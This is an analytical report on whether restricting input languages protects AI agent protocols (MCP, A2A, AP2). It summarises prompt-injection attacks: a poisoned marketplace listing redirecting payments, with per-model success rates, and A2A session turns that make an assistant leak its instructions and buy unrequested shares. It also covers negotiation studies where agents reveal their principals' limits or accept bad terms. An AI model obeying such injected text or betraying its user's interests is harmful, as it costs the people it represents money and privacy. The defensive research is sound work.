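Shellshock, another bug from 2014, comes closest to what LangSec warns about at the top of the Chomsky hierarchy. Bash runs commands on Linux and similar systems, and its input language is a full programming language. Some web servers passed details of a visitor's request to Bash as named values. Bash checked these values for function definitions, and a bug made it also run any commands that followed a definition. A stranger could therefore run commands on the server by including them in a request for a web page.

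Correct code would have prevented that bug, but the web server didn't need to pass a visitor's text to a programming language parser at all. Bratus concludes that exposing any computing power to outside input gives that power to the attacker.

### What the famous cases can't settle

How often competent people failed to write correct code is more useful evidence than whether a smaller language would have prevented a bug, because removing a feature always removes the bugs in it. Heartbleed needed heartbeats, for example, and the Master Key bug needed archives with duplicate names. It is just as easy to say afterwards that correct code would have prevented a bug. Several TLS libraries handled oversized heartbeats properly, but SAML failures recurred even after experts had examined the problem.

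Libraries that avoided Heartbleed did not necessarily have better parsers. GnuTLS, for example, avoided it but had a different bug the same year in how it parsed one of the messages that open a connection.

These are also famous cases, and LangSec's proponents chose many of them to illustrate their argument. OpenSSL and Android are heavily scrutinized because so many people depend on them. A bug in an obscure format may harm its few users just as badly without ever being given a name.

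### From cases to counts

Amusuo, Calvo Méndez and colleagues (2023), in *Systematically Detecting Packet Validation Vulnerabilities in Embedded Network Stacks*, avoided some of this selection by collecting all 81 vulnerabilities that the US National Vulnerability Database listed for the network code of six open-source stacks. An embedded network stack is the software that connects a small device, such as a sensor, to the Internet. They dropped 15 vulnerabilities whose records lacked technical details. They found that 61 of the remaining 66 resulted from poor validation of incoming packets, the small units in which data crosses a network, and set the other five aside.

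All 61 vulnerabilities in the final sample are input-handling bugs because the sample was restricted to them. Before that restriction, 61 of 66 vulnerabilities (92%) were input-handling bugs, which is the more informative figure. One researcher classified every case, and a second independently classified 13 of them, with substantial agreement.

| What the code failed to check | Vulnerabilities | Share |
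|---|---|---|
| A length field inside the packet | 23 | 38% |
| The size of the whole packet | 19 | 31% |
| Another value in the header | 7 | 12% |
| Whether a calculation wrapped around | 2 | 3% |
| Other causes | 10 | 16% |

Most of these vulnerabilities are the same kind of mistake as Heartbleed. In 43 of the 61, the program read or wrote outside the memory it was supposed to use, and the fix was often a single "if" statement. Only one or two fields were involved in 58 of them, so an attacker rarely needed an elaborate message. But there were 40 faulty fields across 15 protocols, so the designers could not have solved the problem by dropping one or two dangerous features.

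The results give some support to LangSec's suspicion of length fields, though less than it might appear from the table. In one case counted under packet size, the Contiki-ng stack set aside 148 bytes for a packet's first fragment and copied the fragment in without checking that it fit. A grammar for the packet would catch this only if it included the device's memory limit. The programming language also matters. The stacks are written in C and C++, and a safer language would have turned many of those 43 cases into errors or crashes without any change to the packets.

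Amusuo and colleagues also examined the test suites of four stacks and found that none systematically tried invalid header values. They built a tool that does this by changing up to three fields in valid packets and sending them to the stack at different stages of a connection. It reproduced all 12 known vulnerabilities they tried it on and found seven new ones in three of the four stacks. Each new one required changes to at most two fields. They also ran four fuzzers, which feed a program semi-random input, for 24 hours on a version of Contiki-ng with five vulnerabilities, and the fuzzers triggered none of them.

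Some of the new bugs had already been reported in other products. In 2018 researchers reported that the FreeRTOS stack divided by a number from the packet without checking that it wasn't zero. Amusuo and colleagues found the same bug in PicoTCP five years later. A written grammar could have excluded zero from that field, and a parser generated from the grammar would have checked for it automatically. The bug fits LangSec's advice on how to write parsers, but it doesn't show that the packet format was too rich. The field was just a number, and the programmers had failed to restrict its value.

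Amusuo and colleagues acknowledge that a small number of people, using particular techniques, may have found most of the vulnerabilities in the sample. If those people mainly sent malformed packets, the sample would overrepresent failures to reject such packets. The 15 poorly documented cases might also have had a different mix of causes from the rest.

The 92% is higher than Momot and colleagues' estimate for OpenSSL, which works out at 74%. The two studies define their categories differently, and neither figure applies to software in general. Network stacks and encryption libraries exist largely to process data from other computers, so input handling is bound to cause many of their bugs. In his slides, Bratus, a leading proponent of LangSec, makes the broader claim that large classes of weaknesses on the 2009 to 2011 CWE/SANS lists of the 25 most dangerous software errors are failures to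 recognize input properly. He is classifying types of error, and gives no share of actual vulnerabilities.

### Comparing larger and smaller languages

Bratus, Patterson and Shubina compared a rich format, XML, with a simpler one, JSON, which the hotel's offer uses. In 2015 they reported over 600 published vulnerabilities associated with XML and about 60 with JSON. Bratus gives the figures as 635 and 58, and notes that 170 of the XML vulnerabilities involved external entities, a feature that lets a document make the parser fetch data from elsewhere. Without those, XML still had about eight times as many as JSON.

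The gap is large, but the counts aren't adjusted for how many programs used each format, for how long, or how hard people had looked for bugs in them. XML is older and had spread through business software before JSON became popular. The external entities also show that a language can be "richer" in what it lets a sender request, as well as in how hard it is to parse. A parser that fetches a file because a document references it may be following the standard perfectly, so this danger would remain even if the language were trivial to parse.

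Bratus, Patterson and Shubina point out that JSON's syntax would be context-free if the names within an object didn't have to be unique. When a sender can use any names, the parser has to store all of them to detect a repeat, and the list grows with the message. The hotel's offer avoids this problem because its schema allows only six names. A recognizer only has to track which of the six have appeared. There are 64 possible combinations, so a finite automaton can reject an offer with two prices. The Android archive had no such limit because its file names were arbitrary.

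The Internet Protocol, which carries packets between networks, is a rare example of a protocol whose input language shrank after people started using it. Its early designers thought it essential that packets could carry variable-length options after the fixed header. In the 1990s, bugs in the code that read these options froze or crashed two firewall products, and a similar bug could crash Macs as late as 2015. Many firewalls came to treat packets with options as suspicious or to drop them. This "rough consensus of firewalls," as Bratus and colleagues call it, in practice reduced the language to the fixed header, which is a regular language.

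They don't report how many bugs this prevented. The next version of the protocol, IPv6, brought back variable-length headers and let senders chain them together. By 2015, some networks were dropping up to 40% of certain kinds of IPv6 packets. A sender who needs one of those headers can follow the standard exactly and still fail to get a message through.

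## What has gone wrong in the protocols AI agents use?

MCP, A2A and AP2 reuse existing formats, mainly JSON. Most of the flaws researchers have reported in software built on these protocols arise after parsing, when a program acts on a message it has read correctly.

### What the messages may contain

In MCP, an agent's software asks a server for a list of tools and then calls one of them. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that names have at most 128 characters and use only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. The description is free text in ordinary English, and it helps the language model choose a tool.

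The schema may restrict less than it appears to, because one of the permitted types is an arbitrary string. In one of the specification's examples, a database tool takes a region and a query, both strings. The query is a whole database command, so a check against the schema would accept any command.

A tool's result may contain text, images, audio, links and whole files, and optionally structured data. A server that publishes a schema for the structured data must follow it, but clients are only advised to check. Servers should also repeat the data as text for older clients. Suppose the hotel's server puts €150 in the data and €140 in the text. An agent that shows its user the text but pays the price in the data has the same problem as one that finds two prices under one name. Error messages are also free text, and clients should pass them to the model so that it can correct its request.

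The July 28, 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) expanded the language for describing a tool's arguments. Until then, a schema could only list the fields, their types and which were required. Now it can also contain alternatives, conditions and references to other schemas. According to the proposal behind the change, the old limits had caused bugs of their own because developers had to work around them. One such bug, in a popular Python library, broke every tool on a server.

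The proposal also names two new risks. A reference can point to a web address, so a careless program might fetch any address a hostile tool definition contains, much as XML parsers did with external entities. Complicated combinations of conditions can take a long time to check. Programs must therefore not fetch such references automatically, and should limit the depth of schemas or the time spent checking them.

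A2A defines messages more loosely. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives each message an identifier, a sender's role and a list of parts. Each part holds either text, raw bytes, a link to a file or any JSON value. A task's status comes from a fixed list that includes "working", "completed" and "input required", but no field in the core message marks the message as an offer or an acceptance. The hotel could send its offer as a JSON value, but the two agents would have to agree separately on what its fields mean.

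Each A2A agent also publishes an Agent Card, which describes its skills through names, tags and examples. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) advises developers to treat the card as untrusted input because its text goes to a language model. A signature can show that nobody has altered the card, but the client still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

Version 1.0 of A2A, which the Agentic AI Foundation says froze on March 12, 2026, changed how a parser distinguishes text, files and JSON values. Parts used to carry a "kind" label, but now the parser checks which field is present. According to Ghumare, this broke every parser written for version 0.3. The official JavaScript library did not reach a stable 1.0 release until July 22. During such a changeover, old and new parsers receive messages in both formats, which is a likely setting for parser differentials. Every request is supposed to name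 its version, and agents must treat a request without one as version 0.3.

AP2 has the narrowest language of the three. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed documents, a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate for how it pays. The traveler can either approve the finished booking on a screen that no language model controls, or sign constraints in advance, such as a maximum of €150 a night, and let the agent sign for any booking that meets them. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, must check the signatures and constraints. Anyone who adds a new kind of constraint must supply a unique name, a schema and an exact procedure for evaluating it. Programs must also match a mandate's version label character for character, the kind of strictness that Sassaman and colleagues asked for.

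But AP2 doesn't define the contents of the checkout, and it leaves the bargaining to other protocols. Although it can keep the traveler's agent from paying €151, it does nothing to stop the hotel from talking the agent up from €120 to €150.

| Protocol | Parts with fixed types or values | Parts that accept arbitrary content |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Arguments and structured results, as far as their schemas restrict them | Descriptions, text results, error messages, files, unrestricted strings |
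| A2A | Sender's role, task status | Text, files, links, any JSON value, skill descriptions |
| AP2 | Mandate type and version, constraints, signatures | Contents of the checkout, which another protocol defines |

### Flaws in three commerce platforms

Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, looked for flaws in software that lets agents find services and pay for them. The study covers CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents and can hire them from a marketplace; uAgents, a Python framework from Fetch.ai; and the sample code for AP2 v0.2.0. Louck reports 33 findings, with 11 in CoralOS, eight in uAgents and 14 in AP2. One of the CoralOS findings is a chain of three others, so there are 32 separate flaws.

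Louck calls an attack structural if it can succeed whatever language model the agent uses, and semantic if its success depends on the model. For example, when CoralOS hires an agent from another server, it asks that server for a wallet address and uses the address it receives without checking whose it is. This allows a structural attack, which a better model would not prevent because no model takes part in that step. A marketplace listing that tells agents to send their payments elsewhere is a semantic attack, because CoralOS delivers the listing to any model but the money moves only if the model obeys.

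Louck grouped the findings by root cause and arrived at six classes, the last of them semantic.

| Root cause | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software accepts registry content without checking that it is genuine | 3 | A false directory entry diverts an agent's messages |
| Software takes a payment destination from an untrusted source | 3 | CoralOS uses whatever wallet address the other server supplies |
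| Credentials appear where others can read them | 4 | A secret in a web address ends up in the server's logs |
| Time passes between checking a payment and recording it | 9 | Two simultaneous requests spend the same token |
| Software doesn't enforce what a sender is allowed to do | 13 | Any agent that presents a valid mandate can get a payment credential |
| A model follows instructions in an agent's description | Counted in the first row | A listing redirects payments |
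| Chain of three flaws | 1 | A poisoned listing, a leaked secret and a false wallet address |

Louck reports a 100% success rate for the structural attacks measured on running systems. Those attacks make up about a third of the findings, and Louck established most of the others by analyzing the code. The rate also applies to attackers who already have the access they need, such as control of the marketplace or the ability to read the server's logs, and to systems left on their default settings. The wallet demonstration stopped before any cryptocurrency moved.

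The races also require the right timing. AP2's sample code checks that a payment token is unused, makes the payment, and only then marks the token as used. If two requests both pass the check before either marks the token, the buyer spends it twice. Louck ran 200 trials in each of several setups. A single process never spent a token twice. Two processes did so in 30% of trials when the gap between checking and recording was 0.1 milliseconds, in 57% when it was two milliseconds, and in every trial when Louck synchronized them. An attacker who can't control the timing that closely may need several attempts.

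Of the 14 AP2 findings, eight affect both the Python and Go versions of the sample code. Three affect only the Python version, and the Go version handles the same steps correctly. Louck attributes the remaining three to gaps in the specification, including a failure to enforce limits on who receives the money. However, Louck describes a design with Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates, while the v0.2 specification has only Checkout and Payment Mandates, so it is unclear whether all three gaps exist in the current text.

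Louck notified all three vendors on July 6, 2026. Google's reward program for open-source vulnerabilities declined the AP2 reports because of the tier they fell into, so Louck filed three security advisories on GitHub instead. CoralOS and Fetch.ai had not replied when Louck published on July 27. Version 1.4.0 of CoralOS fixed one of the 11 findings about it, a race condition in how it deducts spending from a budget, but the code behind the other ten had not changed. Louck withheld the exploit code and exact locations until October 4 to give the vendors time to fix the vulnerabilities.

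### How often models obeyed a poisoned listing

To measure the semantic part of the marketplace attack, Louck gave eight models from five companies a listing containing an instruction to pay the attacker's wallet. The listing had three versions, which presented the instruction as a compliance rule, a technical override or an order from an authority. Louck tested each version 20 times per model at each of three temperature settings, which control how random the output is. The 1,440 trials, 180 per model, cost 72 cents in total. An attack counted as successful only if the model selected the attacker's wallet for the payment, not if it merely quoted the address in a refusal.

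| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

Louck concludes that a model's resistance comes from its alignment training, which teaches it how to behave, rather than from its size. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, never complied, whereas GPT-4o usually did. This explanation is plausible, but the eight models differ in many other ways, and the study did not isolate the effect of alignment training. Zero successes in 180 trials is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%, and an attacker could try wordings other than the three tested. None of the eight is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the differences between them are better evidence that the choice of model matters than of how current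 agents would behave.

Among the models that refused, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the text as a prompt injection, Llama 3.3 objected to possible fraud, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left the address out without comment. Louck would rather have the software show the payment destination to the user than rely on the model to recognize an attack.

### A checkpoint outside the platforms

Louck also built a defense called PCAT, a program that sits between agents and commerce services and inspects their web requests. It checks that registries have signed their answers and that a payment address belongs to the party claiming it. It blocks forged requests from other websites and any redirect to a destination not on an approved list. It checks and records each payment in one uninterrupted step, and lets only registered callers use sensitive tools. Anyone can add it without changing the platforms' code.

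In Louck's tests, PCAT stopped every attack from four of the five structural classes and let through all 10,000 harmless requests. Its slowest check took about 0.2 milliseconds. PCAT can only issue a warning for the fifth class, credentials in web addresses, because the platform itself has to move the secret somewhere safer.

The result for the four classes covers less than it seems to. By Louck's count, 14 of the 33 findings lie outside the traffic that PCAT can inspect, in places such as stored keys and the platforms' internal files. Eight of those 14 belong to the class of 13 authorization flaws, and Louck's success rate of zero for that class comes from tests on four others. PCAT also needs the registries to sign their answers. To check who owns a payment address, it needs a working identity lookup service, and without one it logs the request and lets it through. It does not address semantic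 attacks. Louck found and fixed several bugs in PCAT and recommends an outside review before anyone deploys it.

### Would a smaller language have helped?

Only one of PCAT's checks, the list of approved redirects, looks much like a smaller input language. Louck did not sort the findings by whether a grammar could have prevented them, so any count has to be inferred from the descriptions. Nine findings are races and 13 are missing authorization, which suggests that a grammar could not have prevented 22 of the 33. A grammar would accept two valid payment requests that arrive at the same moment, or a well-formed request from the wrong sender.

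However, 22 is probably too high. Louck's class of races includes a server that accepts messages of any size, which a maximum length would fix. The authorization class includes two cases in which a caller could choose a more expensive language model than the operator had configured, which a request language with no field for the model would have prevented. It also includes a login page that would redirect the user to any website, which a short list of permitted destinations would have prevented. A limit on amounts might have prevented a fifth finding, in which a subtraction takes a budget below its minimum. Without these five, 17 of the 33 findings still look like problems that no message grammar could solve.

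A smaller language would not have prevented most of the other 11 either. A thief's wallet address has the same form as an honest user's, and a grammar does not protect keys that a program stores unencrypted. The poisoned marketplace listing is the clearest exception, because its instruction is in a free-text description. Without that field, a hostile marketplace could still recommend a dishonest agent, but it could not give the model instructions in English.

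This is very different from the embedded network stacks that Amusuo and colleagues studied, where most of the vulnerabilities were input-handling bugs. The programming languages probably explain part of the difference. CoralOS runs on Kotlin and the code Louck tested in the other two platforms is in Python, and both languages prevent most accidental memory corruption. Louck also looked mainly at credentials, payments and sessions, so a researcher who sent the same platforms many malformed messages might have found different vulnerabilities.

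### Web addresses as input

A smaller language would have helped more against a flaw found in several MCP servers in 2026. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had fixed it by October. Each server took a web address, or part of one, from an agent and sent a request there without checking where the address led. Anyone steering the agent could therefore make the server contact systems inside the organization's network, an attack known as server-side request forgery.

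All five cases were reported by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher who had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no code in common would make the same mistake. The five cases fit that prediction, but Mohiuddin was looking for exactly this flaw, so they don't show how common it is among MCP servers.

JPMorgan's case comes close to a comparison between a larger and a smaller input language. Its server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched content. One limited the risk by checking the domain against a short list of permitted ones, while the other, by Mohiuddin's account, fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan had adapted the component from an Amazon Web Services project that avoided the flaw by never fetching addresses from callers.

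Checking the text of an address isn't always enough, because the owner of a domain name can change which machine it leads to. A name that looks harmless during the check may lead to an internal system when the server connects. Google's flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of its MCP Toolbox for Databases and has a severity score of 8.0 out of 10. The fix added lists of allowed and blocked network addresses, and protection against domain names that change destination. Weaviate restricted the setting to Google's own servers. According to Mohiuddin, five MCP servers run by the US federal government, including one for veterans' claims, still had unresolved findings in October.

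### Extra turns in a conversation

Other attacks need several messages. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated one that uses A2A's support for long conversations. A user's financial assistant asks another company's research agent for market news. Before delivering the news, the research agent sends other messages, which the assistant treats as part of the task. In the first demonstration, the assistant revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, it bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown the user only the final news summary.

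Unit 42 does not consider this a vulnerability in A2A. The attack works because the assistant trusts whatever its partner sends during a session, and it could work under any protocol that retains earlier turns. The group had not seen the attack in real use, and two demonstrations are too few to tell how often it would work.

A2A explicitly allows an agent to ask for more input in the middle of a task, so a grammar for A2A would accept the extra messages. Stricter rules on message order could block the unexpected turns, but they would also hinder legitimate questions, such as a hotel's agent asking whether the traveler wants twin beds. Limiting such questions to fixed fields would leave much less room for hidden instructions.

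Unit 42 recommends that people confirm sensitive actions through a channel the language model can't influence, such as a notification on their phone. It also suggests comparing each message with the user's original request and ending the session if the conversation drifts from it. Signed Agent Cards would make it harder to impersonate a partner, but would not help against a genuine partner that turns hostile.

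Unit 42 considers MCP servers less exposed because they generally handle each call separately. The July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). But a server can still answer a call by asking for more input, and it can keep a shopping basket between calls by giving the agent an identifier to send back each time. The specification advises servers that can identify the caller to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the basket. Many of the platforms' functions in Louck's study lacked this sort of check.

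## What changes when a language model reads the message?

The hotel's note reaches the traveler's language model as part of one long text. The software puts the traveler's instructions first, then the conversation so far, then the hotel's latest message. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token is likely to come next. It repeats this until it has written a reply or a call to another program.

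Nothing in this process ensures that the model treats only the traveler's words as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, compares models with databases. A programmer can send a database the command and the guest's surname separately, and the database will then never run the surname as a command, even if it contains an apostrophe. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can mark the hotel's text as untrusted, or train the model to give priority to its owner's instructions. Both make attacks harder, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever be able to prevent them entirely.

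This is why the hotel's note can get the agent to reveal the €150 ceiling even when every check on the offer works as designed.

Telling the agent to ignore all instructions from the other side would not work either, because the traveler would probably want it to follow some of them, such as the hotel's "Reply by 18:00 to keep this rate." *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to cook, which should obey a web page that gives an oven temperature but not one that tells it to email out private data. The paper therefore defines this kind of prompt injection as an instruction that comes from an unauthenticated source and leads to an action that doesn't serve the user's task. A recognizer that is given only the text of the instruction can't test either condition.

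Payments are a hard case for this definition. In another example from Siu and colleagues, a recipe page tells an agent ordering ingredients which saved payment method to use. They call this a violation because only the user should choose. But paying serves the task, so their formal definition would allow the instruction. A hotel that names the account for its deposit raises the same problem.

### Checking what the model writes

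The model's output is easier to treat as a formal language than its input. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, von Hippel and Miyazono (2025) base their argument on two features of current systems: structured output, where the model replies in a set format such as JSON and ordinary code parses the reply, and tool use, where the model writes a command and other software carries it out. Maitai, a company that routes requests to language models, told them that about 21% of its customers' requests involved structured outputs and 33% involved tool calls, and that few involved both.

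Both features let an attacker reach ordinary software through the model. The attacker sends text that leads the model to write malformed or harmful output, which then exploits a bug in the parser or misuses the tool. According to von Hippel and Miyazono, developers tend to build these parsers piecemeal and run them alongside the main application without isolation. Some database tools execute whatever command the model writes. A safer tool would accept only a small, predefined subset of the database's language, much as Dejector does for commands that contain a guest's surname.

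They also surveyed founders of startups backed by the investor Y Combinator, but only five took part. Four used structured outputs, one had written a custom parser, and four had security concerns. The two researchers call these results anecdotal. Von Hippel is an executive at a startup that Y Combinator also backed.

Their argument is convincing for the model's output. A call to the traveler's wallet has a grammar, so code can check it before any money moves. The argument is much less useful for the hotel's incoming note, which can do damage even when the model's output is well formed.

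### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding, which von Hippel and Miyazono trace to work by Willard and Louf, can keep a model's output within a grammar. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A separate program tracks the reply's position in the grammar and rules out every token that couldn't continue a valid message, so the next token comes from the rest. Where the grammar requires a number of nights, for example, the model can write "3" but not "several". Willard and Louf's method can use a pushdown automaton for the tracking, so the grammar can include nested brackets.

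A finished reply is then certain to fit the grammar. Many products guarantee less. For instance, OpenAI's JSON mode did not guarantee that a reply would match the developer's schema when von Hippel and Miyazono wrote, so a reply might lack a field that the program needed, such as a price.

The guarantee covers only the reply's form. A grammar could cap the price at €150, but it couldn't stop the agent from paying the full €150 when the hotel would have taken less, and neither could AP2's signed limits. If the reply has a free-text field, the agent can also write the traveler's ceiling there.

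*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) shows that an agent can follow the required message format and still represent someone badly. Liu had 17 open-weight models, released in 2025 and 2026, bargain for simulated people over matters such as refunds, medical bills and deposits. Every reply had to be a JSON object containing a message and one of eight actions, such as "propose" or "accept". The software checked the format after each reply instead of constraining the model's output, and allowed one retry. The models reached 13,755 agreements. In 48% of them, the agent had broken a duty to the person it represented by accepting terms below the person's limit, acting without a required approval or revealing something confidential.

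Many of these failures occurred in the message field. In one case, a Gemma 4 model told an internet provider that its client would settle for anything "at or above $145," and the provider paid exactly $145. Liu also tried adding ordinary code to block unauthorized agreements by one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The code stopped nearly all of them but had no effect on what the model disclosed, because it didn't inspect the messages.

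### Is persuasion a parsing problem?

Nobody can list every wording of an attack in advance, which is why David C distrusts filters that look for known phrases. This partly supports extending LangSec's argument to say that natural language has unbounded complexity, so nobody can defend an agent that accepts it.

Some of LangSec's practical advice also applies when a language model reads the message. David C wants ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's text should have only that party's privileges. An agent reading the hotel's note should therefore have no more access to the traveler's wallet than the hotel does. This rule is harder to follow when negotiating than when summarizing email, because the agent needs to know the traveler's limit while it responds to the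 hotel's message.

The complexity of a message's grammar is a poor measure of the danger when a language model reads it. The hotel's short note already belongs to a regular language, yet a few words in it can mislead a model.

Unlike a parser bug, persuasion also doesn't require any misreading. A database that runs part of a surname as a command has misread the surname. But if the hotel writes that only one room is left and the traveler's agent raises its bid, the agent may have understood the sentence perfectly. The sentence would be the same whether or not the hotel was lying. Putting the claim in a field called `rooms_left` would let a recognizer check that it was a whole number, but the hotel could still lie about the number.

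Prompt injection is closer to a parsing failure, because the model treats part of the hotel's text as if it came from the model's owner. Restricting the language used in messages should therefore help more against injection than against persuasion. Experiments on negotiating agents mostly fit this prediction, although few cleanly separate injection from persuasion.

### Manipulation in negotiation experiments

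The most striking success for injection involved GPT-4o mini, a small, old model that also followed the instructions in Louck's poisoned listing every time. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then set the agents against each other in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini.

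The entry that claimed the most value for itself injected commands to make opponents reveal what they might offer. Whenever an opponent then proposed something worse, the entry asked how it was supposed to do that, a technique from the negotiation author Chris Voss. The competition can't show how much each tactic contributed to its success. Opponents' ratings of the experience put the entry in the bottom 4% of agents, which kept it from winning the overall title. The agent with the best combined results planned at length before bargaining, and its instructions included safeguards against revealing those plans.

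Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but claimed less value in those deals, while dominant agents claimed more. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't assign these traits at random, so other differences between the instructions may explain part of the pattern.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models in a simulated market built largely at Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, asked the businesses' agents questions in free text, and received order proposals with fixed fields for items, quantities and prices. In the manipulation tests, a business changed its description to include fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or a weaker or stronger prompt injection.

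Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it, though the stronger prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. Prompt injection often diverted all payments to the manipulative business when the model was GPT-4o or one of two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B. Fake credentials and reviews also won the business extra payments from the two small models. The fixed fields in the order proposals did not protect the models, because the manipulation came through the description.

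Liu comes closest to separating injection from persuasion. Each bargaining situation appeared in seven versions, one with a cooperative opponent and six with opponents using different tactics. Four of the tactics changed only the opponent's words, not its pattern of concessions. An agent achieved "faithful success" if it reached the right outcome without breaking any of the three duties. The average rate of faithful success against the cooperative opponent was 38%.

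| Tactic | Change in faithful success (points) | Change in breaches (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (words only) | −12 | +16 |
| Asking for private information (words only) | −3 | +4 |
| False urgency (words only) | 0 | +1 |
| False authority (words only) | +1 | 0 |
| Extreme opening offer and slow concessions | −7 | +6 |
| Refusing to move and claiming the offer is final | −9 | +3 |

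False deadlines and invented rules had no measurable effect. Injection did the most harm on average, and models followed the injected instruction in 5% to 57% of the episodes that contained one. But the opponent's messages came from templates, so a salesperson, or a strong model that tailored its appeals, might be more persuasive. Liu also switched off or limited the models' reasoning and left out the leading proprietary models.

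Emotional pressure may work on stronger models. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against sellers that begged, insulted them or refused to yield. Against the insulting seller, the most capable general-purpose reasoning models earned a reward of 0.139, while a model trained to negotiate earned 0.501. The seller's instructions may have changed its prices as well as its language, so the insults may not fully explain the low reward.

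### Pressure without words

The extreme opening offer in Liu's table reduced faithful success more than half as much as injection did, and a hotel could make such an offer with only a price field. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) also found that opening offers heavily influenced the agreements their agents reached, even when the agents had accurately worked out what the other side wanted.

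Timing can also sway an agent. In Magentic Marketplace, every model chose the first proposal it received in 60% to 100% of cases. Third proposals rarely won, and Bansal and colleagues estimated that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted nearly every written manipulation, took the first proposal every time in some conditions. A stricter message format would not prevent this, but software could hold back proposals until several had arrived.

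In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), two copies of the same model haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap, each sending a price and a free-text message every round. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. When only one side knew the other's limit, the informed side often made misleading claims, yet the uninformed side got the better price with all five models. The uninformed side's opening offers usually went beyond the informed side's true limit, and the informed side conceded too much in response.

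The researchers then removed the messages from the games between copies of GPT-5.2, leaving the agents to exchange only numbers. With messages, uninformed buyers had moved the price away from an even split by 17.8% of the gap between the two sides' limits. Without messages, they still moved it by 9.5%, more than half as much. For uninformed sellers, the figure fell from 7.3% to 5.6%, a drop that could be due to chance.

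Messages had more effect on some agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues had trained to maximize profit. In one setting, a trained seller that priced aggressively closed 63% of its deals when it could send messages and 2.5% when it couldn't. With messages, the same training method produced sellers whose average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyers lost money. Ordinary code that compared each price with the buyer's limit would have blocked any purchase above that limit, whatever the seller wrote.

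### The same message, a different reader

A message that is harmless to one model can cost another money. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) had 15 agents play 1,049 games in which one agent asked for money and the other held $100 and was supposed to keep it. The agents included Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as well as smaller open models. The identity of the agent holding the money explained 47% of the variation in the amount transferred, and the identity of the agent asking for it explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%.

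Switching the appeal from one needy person to a group in crisis changed what the askers wrote but had no detectable effect on the amounts. The rules prohibited threats and deception, so the results apply to honest persuasion and provide little evidence about prompt injection.

The agents that lost least tended to refuse the first request, a habit that training could add or remove. Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant did the persuading. Afterwards it gave away 84% of its money on average, up from 12%. Training another small model to imitate two agents that never lost cut its losses from 95% to 1%. A company that trains an agent to sell could make it much worse at keeping money. Tests of whether the agent refuses harmful requests wouldn't reveal the change, because asking for money isn't prohibited.

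In Anthropic's employee market, the choice of model also mattered more than the instructions. Anthropic ran parallel versions of the market in which it randomly assigned some people the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, since they rated their deals as fair as everyone else's.

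## What does a negotiation need to be able to say?

Restricting what two agents can write can also rule out deals that both sides would like. The loss may be small for a simple purchase. If the traveler would pay up to €150 a night and the hotel would accept as little as €120, any price in between suits both, and the agents can find one using only a price field.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested something close to this with agents that bargained over supply contracts. When the agents could send only numbers and accept or reject, without the messages that normally accompany their offers, they still reached agreement 96.4% of the time. Removing the messages modestly lowered agreement and efficiency (the share of possible gains from trade that the two sides capture) and made the bargaining slightly longer. Without messages, agents on flagship models achieved 98.3% efficiency and baseline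 agents 87.7%. But the contracts consisted of numbers, so the agents had little to explain.

An agent can also reach agreement often and still get poor deals. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of 13 language models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached agreement 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.522 for its share of the surplus, the value between the two sides' limits. Claude Opus 4.6, which also reached agreement at least 97% of the time, scored 0.694.
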